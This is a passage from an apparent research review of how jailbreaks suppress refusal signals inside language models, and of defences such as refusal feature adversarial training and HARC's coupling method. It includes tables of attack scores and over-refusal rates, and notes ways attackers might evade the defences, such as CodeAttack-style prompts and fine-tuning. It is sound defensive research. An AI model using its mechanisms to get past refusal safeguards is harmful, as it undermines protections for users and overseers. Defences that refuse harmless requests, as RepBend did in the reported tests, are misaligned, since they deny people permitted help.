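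An attack that doesn't use a story might give (0, 0.3) when it succeeds and (0, 0.9) when it fails. The probe predicts failure both times, so it is right only half the time on a balanced set. But subtracting the story jailbreak vector, (1, −1), from the successful state gives (−1, 1.3), so the model refuses in every case where the attack had succeeded.

Restoring refusal can make jailbreaks seem more alike than they are, because a strong enough push toward refusal may stop almost any of them. When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted hidden states toward those of prompts without the scenario, harmful answers became less common, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. Ball and colleagues' tests with random vectors show that disruption alone doesn't explain their result, but they don't rule out a general push toward refusal, which would stop jailbreaks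 however they worked.

The evidence best fits the view that jailbreaks act on different features and components early in the computation but often weaken related refusal signals later. Such attacks could weaken the same signals without sharing a refusal-escape direction in the input. To test this, researchers could build a probe and a jailbreak vector from the same attack, at the same layer of the same model, and try both on the same new attacks. Repeating this at each layer would show where, if anywhere, the attacks begin to have similar effects.

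## Whether existing escape directions can be removed, and whether that stops jailbreaks

If jailbreaks depend on existing escape directions, weakening those directions should also stop kinds of attack the model wasn't trained on. Success against an attack used in training would be weak evidence, because the model might only have learned to recognise that attack's wording.

The model must also keep answering harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. In an extreme case from *HARC*'s comparison of safety methods, Qwen2.5 7B refused every harmless request in two test collections after training with a method called RepBend. Its average attack score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.632 to 0.019, but with so many refusals, that drop provides no evidence about how jailbreaks work. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is therefore the main side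 effect to measure alongside attack success.

### Why exact removal can conflict with usefulness

Chen and colleagues have a theorem about this trade-off. They argue that self-attention and the MLPs have to remove RED, because a model can't directly adjust the other three families of source. These modules could change the directions around a source so that it vanishes, add leakage that cancels it, or weaken the channels that carry it back to the input. But the model also needs them to answer harmless requests.

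The theorem compares three functions of the input X:

- E(X) is the combined effect that self-attention and the MLPs actually have on RED.
- E_h(X) is the effect that would make RED exactly zero.
- E_b(X) is the effect that they must have for the model to behave as intended on harmless requests.

Removing RED requires E = E_h throughout a region of harmful inputs, and preserving usefulness requires E = E_b throughout a region of harmless ones. Both regions lie inside a larger connected region, Ω, where a path within Ω connects any two of its points. By the theorem, no single set of weights can meet both requirements if E_h and E_b differ anywhere on Ω.

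As with the earlier result about individual sources, the proof assumes that the functions are real-analytic, so any two that agree on a small open patch of Ω agree on all of it (the identity theorem). If some set of weights met both requirements, E would equal E_h on the harmful region and therefore on all of Ω. E would also equal E_b on the harmless region, so E_h and E_b would agree there and, by the identity theorem, on all of Ω. This contradicts the assumption that they differ.

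Suppose the input is a single number x. Harmful inputs lie between 1 and 2, where the function must equal E_h = x², and harmless inputs lie between 7 and 8, where it must equal E_b = 3x. An analytic function that equals x² between 1 and 2 must equal x² everywhere, so at x = 7.5 it equals 56.25 instead of the required 22.5.

### What the theorem leaves open

Chen and colleagues call the trade-off conditional because they don't prove that E_h and E_b differ in every real model. They reasonably consider it very restrictive to require the two to be identical, but they acknowledge that harmless behaviour is hard to specify exactly. Most questions have many good answers, so a developer would probably accept many different functions as E_b. Exact removal would make the model less useful only if E_h differed from all of them.

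The conflict also depends on both requirements being exact. In the example with one number, consider

E(x) = (1 − s(x)) × x² + s(x) × 3x,  where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 4.5)))

This function is analytic. The switch s is almost 0 on the harmful range, so E stays within a billionth of x² there. On the harmless range s is almost 1, so E stays within a billionth of 3x. The theorem rules out an error of exactly zero, but the error can still be too small to matter.

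A practical trade-off could still exist. Harmful and harmless requests can be very similar, as if the harmful range ended at 2 and the harmless range began at 2.001. The switch would then have to be far steeper, and a model with a limited number of weights might not be able to learn it. This trade-off would come from the model's capacity and training, which the theorem does not cover. Chen and colleagues say that suppressing RED below some threshold may be enough in practice, and they leave the trade-off involved in partial suppression to future work.

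The theorem is also limited to a region Ω where the model's discrete choices stay the same, because the functions are analytic only there. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, Ω can't include inputs that take different routes. If harmful and harmless requests take different routes, the theorem does not apply to them.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

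The closest experiments train models to withstand changes to their hidden states. In adversarial training, researchers look for the disturbance that does the most damage and train the model to behave well despite it. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) applied this to hidden states in latent adversarial training. The objective for such methods is

max over θ of E[ min over δ of z(H + δ) ]

Here E is again an average over examples, H is the model's hidden states on a harmful request, δ is a change of limited size, and z measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing over complying. The inner minimisation finds the δ that lowers z most, and the outer maximisation adjusts the weights θ to keep z high despite that change.

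Finding the worst δ for every example takes a lot of computation. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) replaced the search with a single edit that removes the refusal direction, because jailbreaks seemed to have a similar effect. They applied GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten templates to 400 harmful requests in three models. On average, successful attacks shifted the hidden states in roughly the opposite direction to refusal in all but the earliest layers. Resetting the refusal signal to its average for the original requests effectively disabled all four attacks. As with the transferred jailbreak vectors, though, a push toward refusal might stop an attack regardless of how it worked.

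During training, Yu and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction for each batch, set every harmful request's component along that direction to the harmless average, and trained the model to refuse anyway. Suppose two harmful requests have hidden states (3, 2) and (3, 0), and harmless requests average (1, 1). The refusal direction is (1, 0), and the edit changes the harmful states to (1, 2) and (1, 0). Their average now matches the harmless one, so the model has to learn to refuse based on a difference that doesn't show up in the averages, such as a second number far from 1.

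Yu and colleagues report that this made all three models significantly more robust to a wide range of attacks, preserved general abilities such as question answering, and took much less computation than earlier adversarial training. The models were trained on edited hidden states rather than actual jailbreaks, so these gains are close to what we would expect if attacks exploit an existing weakness. But the method gives the models other ways to refuse when the usual signal is missing, without removing an escape direction, so an attack might still weaken that signal as easily as before.

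Attackers have also continued to adapt. *HARC* notes that multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo bypass even strong defences that act on hidden states.

### Harmfulness and refusal during the response

*HARC* measures the harmfulness and refusal signals in both the prompt and the response. It uses the same two prompt positions as Zhao and colleagues, and averages the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the response. To get harmful responses for comparison, the researchers removed the refusal direction.

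The harmfulness direction in the response is the average for harmful responses minus the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction in the response is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful responses. With the two directions in the prompt, there are four in total.

In Llama 3.1 8B, all four directions overlapped heavily in layer 12, but by layer 27 harmfulness and refusal had largely separated, and the cosine between the two response directions was 0.27. The separation was less clear in Qwen2.5 7B, where the same cosine was 0.69.

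The three attacks described earlier weakened different signals in the prompt. During the response, however, both signals were strong for the role-play attack and PAIR, about as strong as for plain harmful requests. The researchers conclude that these models recognise harmful content as they write it, but too late to change how they respond. For CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, the signals were only moderate. The comparison uses the response token at which each group's signals peaked, so it doesn't show that they stayed strong throughout.

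### Coupling the two signals

The training method in *HARC* tries to make harmfulness and refusal signals appear together, so that an attack can't weaken just one of them. For each harmful prompt it adds the penalty

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

where p_harm is the cosine between the hidden state and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is the same for refusal. If a request has p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, and training pushes the refusal signal up. For harmless prompts, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes down any positive signal. The method applies the same penalties to the response.

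The method also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and it penalises changes to the model's probabilities on harmless ones. The formula doesn't directly tie the two signals together. The penalty raises both on the training requests, and the method relies on repeated training to make them appear together on other requests.

After training, role-play and PAIR prompts produced both signals and moved close to plain harmful requests, but CodeAttack prompts stayed close to harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the method can only strengthen an existing signal, and CodeAttack prompts produce almost none. The refusal-escape account also leaves out this kind of attack, because the model seems not to detect the harm in the prompt.

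### Attack scores and over-refusal

The researchers tested PAIR, CodeAttack, persuasive rewording and DeepInception, which sets the request inside nested fictional scenes. The training data contained none of the test prompts. A judge model rated each response from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies), and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1.

Their attack success rate isn't the percentage of attacks that succeed. If 10 of 100 responses score 5 and the rest score 1, the rate is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if 40 responses score 2, for giving a warning or general information, and the other 60 score 1, even though none fully complies.

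The table gives the average score over the four attacks, the score for CodeAttack alone, and how often the models refused harmless requests from two collections, XSTest and CoCoNot.

| Model and training | Average attack score | CodeAttack | Refused, XSTest | Refused, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.430 | 0.350 | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Refusal training only | 0.157 | 0.455 | 23.9% | 27.5% |
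| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.295 | 87.8% | 80.5% |
| Coupling | 0.092 | 0.290 | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Coupling, then preference optimisation | 0.015 | 0.060 | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 0.632 | 0.417 | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Refusal training only | 0.257 | 0.505 | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| RepBend | 0.019 | 0.025 | 100% | 100% |
| Coupling | 0.133 | 0.340 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Coupling, then preference optimisation | 0.260 | 0.190 | 5.7% | 9.4% |

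Coupling greatly reduced the average attack score in both models with little or no increase in over-refusal. On XSTest, over-refusal fell. This suggests that these models can become much more robust without losing much usefulness, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns exact removal.

Training on refusals alone had much greater drawbacks and made both models more vulnerable to CodeAttack. Adding preference optimisation after coupling nearly eliminated successful attacks on Llama but more than doubled over-refusal on CoCoNot. On Qwen, it doubled the average attack score.

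Coupling raised over-refusal more noticeably in larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average attack score fell from 0.618 to 0.064, while over-refusal on CoCoNot rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. In Qwen2.5 72B, the score fell from 0.523 to 0.148 and over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. The Qwen model refused about five times as many harmless CoCoNot requests as before, although *HARC* describes over-refusal as close to the original level.

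### How much the coupling itself contributed

To find out which part of the training helped, the researchers removed the coupling penalties and kept the rest. On three of the attacks (all but DeepInception), the original Llama 3.1 8B had an average score of 0.492. Without the penalties, training on refusals while preserving harmless behaviour lowered it to 0.233. The full method lowered it to 0.120, so about 70% of the improvement didn't need the penalties. For Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were 0.631, 0.400 and 0.173, so about half of the improvement didn't need them.

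The penalties still cut the remaining score by about half in both models, but the researchers did not try the same penalties with random directions. That test would show whether the gain depended on harmfulness and refusal in particular, or whether any pressure to separate the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts would have helped.

The improvement was also fragile, since fine-tuning the trained Llama model on about 160 harmful examples returned it to its original behaviour. Circuit Breakers, a method that redirects the hidden states of harmful text more broadly, kept some of its effect until about 400 examples. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, so the result doesn't show that the original escape directions survived the training, but it does suggest that coupling made a narrow change to the model.

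An attacker who can only write prompts might also get around the defence by searching for prompts that activate neither signal, as CodeAttack largely does already. The tests did not include attacks designed to defeat coupling, so the results may overstate how well it would work once attackers knew about it.

### Stopping jailbreaks without shrinking RED

A defence might stop every jailbreak, and still let the model answer every harmless request, without changing RED. For example, take a toy model that refuses when r = 2h − c is above 1, where h is harmfulness and c is cues. The table compares the original formula with three possible results of training. The harmful requests have h = 1, the harmless one has h = 0.2, and c is zero except in the jailbreaks.

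| Refusal score r | Plain harmful request | Jailbreak, c = 1.5 | Stronger jailbreak, c = 2.2 | Harmless request | Length of RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2h − c (original) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2h − 0.2c | 2 | 1.7 | 1.56 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2h − c + 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 3h − c | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

All three changes stop the ordinary jailbreak, but only the formula with 0.2c has a smaller RED. Adding 1 to every score makes the model refuse the harmless request, so a test of over-refusal would detect this problem. Like the formula with 0.2c, 3h − c passes that test, because it makes refusal depend more strongly on harm, but it leaves the cues as influential as before. In this example, a stronger jailbreak can distinguish the two formulas, which is one reason tests against adaptive attacks matter.

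Coupling could work like the formula 3h − c, since it strengthens refusal when the model detects harm. It could also shrink RED. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt were more closely aligned in the trained layers and later ones. If the harmfulness direction stood for U_T, the harm-sensitive directions in the final hidden state, and the refusal direction stood for Y, then raising their cosine from 0.1 to 0.8 would cut the share of Y's squared length outside U_T from 99% to 36%, and the terminal source would shrink with it. But the two directions were measured at different tokens, and, as with a probe, the harmfulness direction may not lie in U_T, so the results can't show whether RED shrank.

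Refusal feature adversarial training leaves the same uncertainty. Its effect might come from a smaller RED, additional ways to refuse, or more practice at refusing. Neither method computes the input sensitivity J∗Y, so neither can distinguish these explanations. Researchers could distinguish them by measuring RED before and after training, with Y and U chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the jailbreaks.

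A more direct experiment would penalise the length of RED during training. This would take a lot of compute, because RED is computed from a gradient and training would have to differentiate it again. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

Another test would take less compute because it requires no training. Researchers could take the change in embeddings from the padded harmful prompt to its jailbreak, subtract the component along RED at the padded prompt, and run the model on the resulting embeddings. If the model refused again, but removing an equally large random component did not restore refusal, that would be evidence that the jailbreak depends on a direction already present at the padded prompt. If the model still answered without the RED component, the jailbreak might rely on other directions, or the model might be too nonlinear for the starting direction to matter by the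 end of the path.
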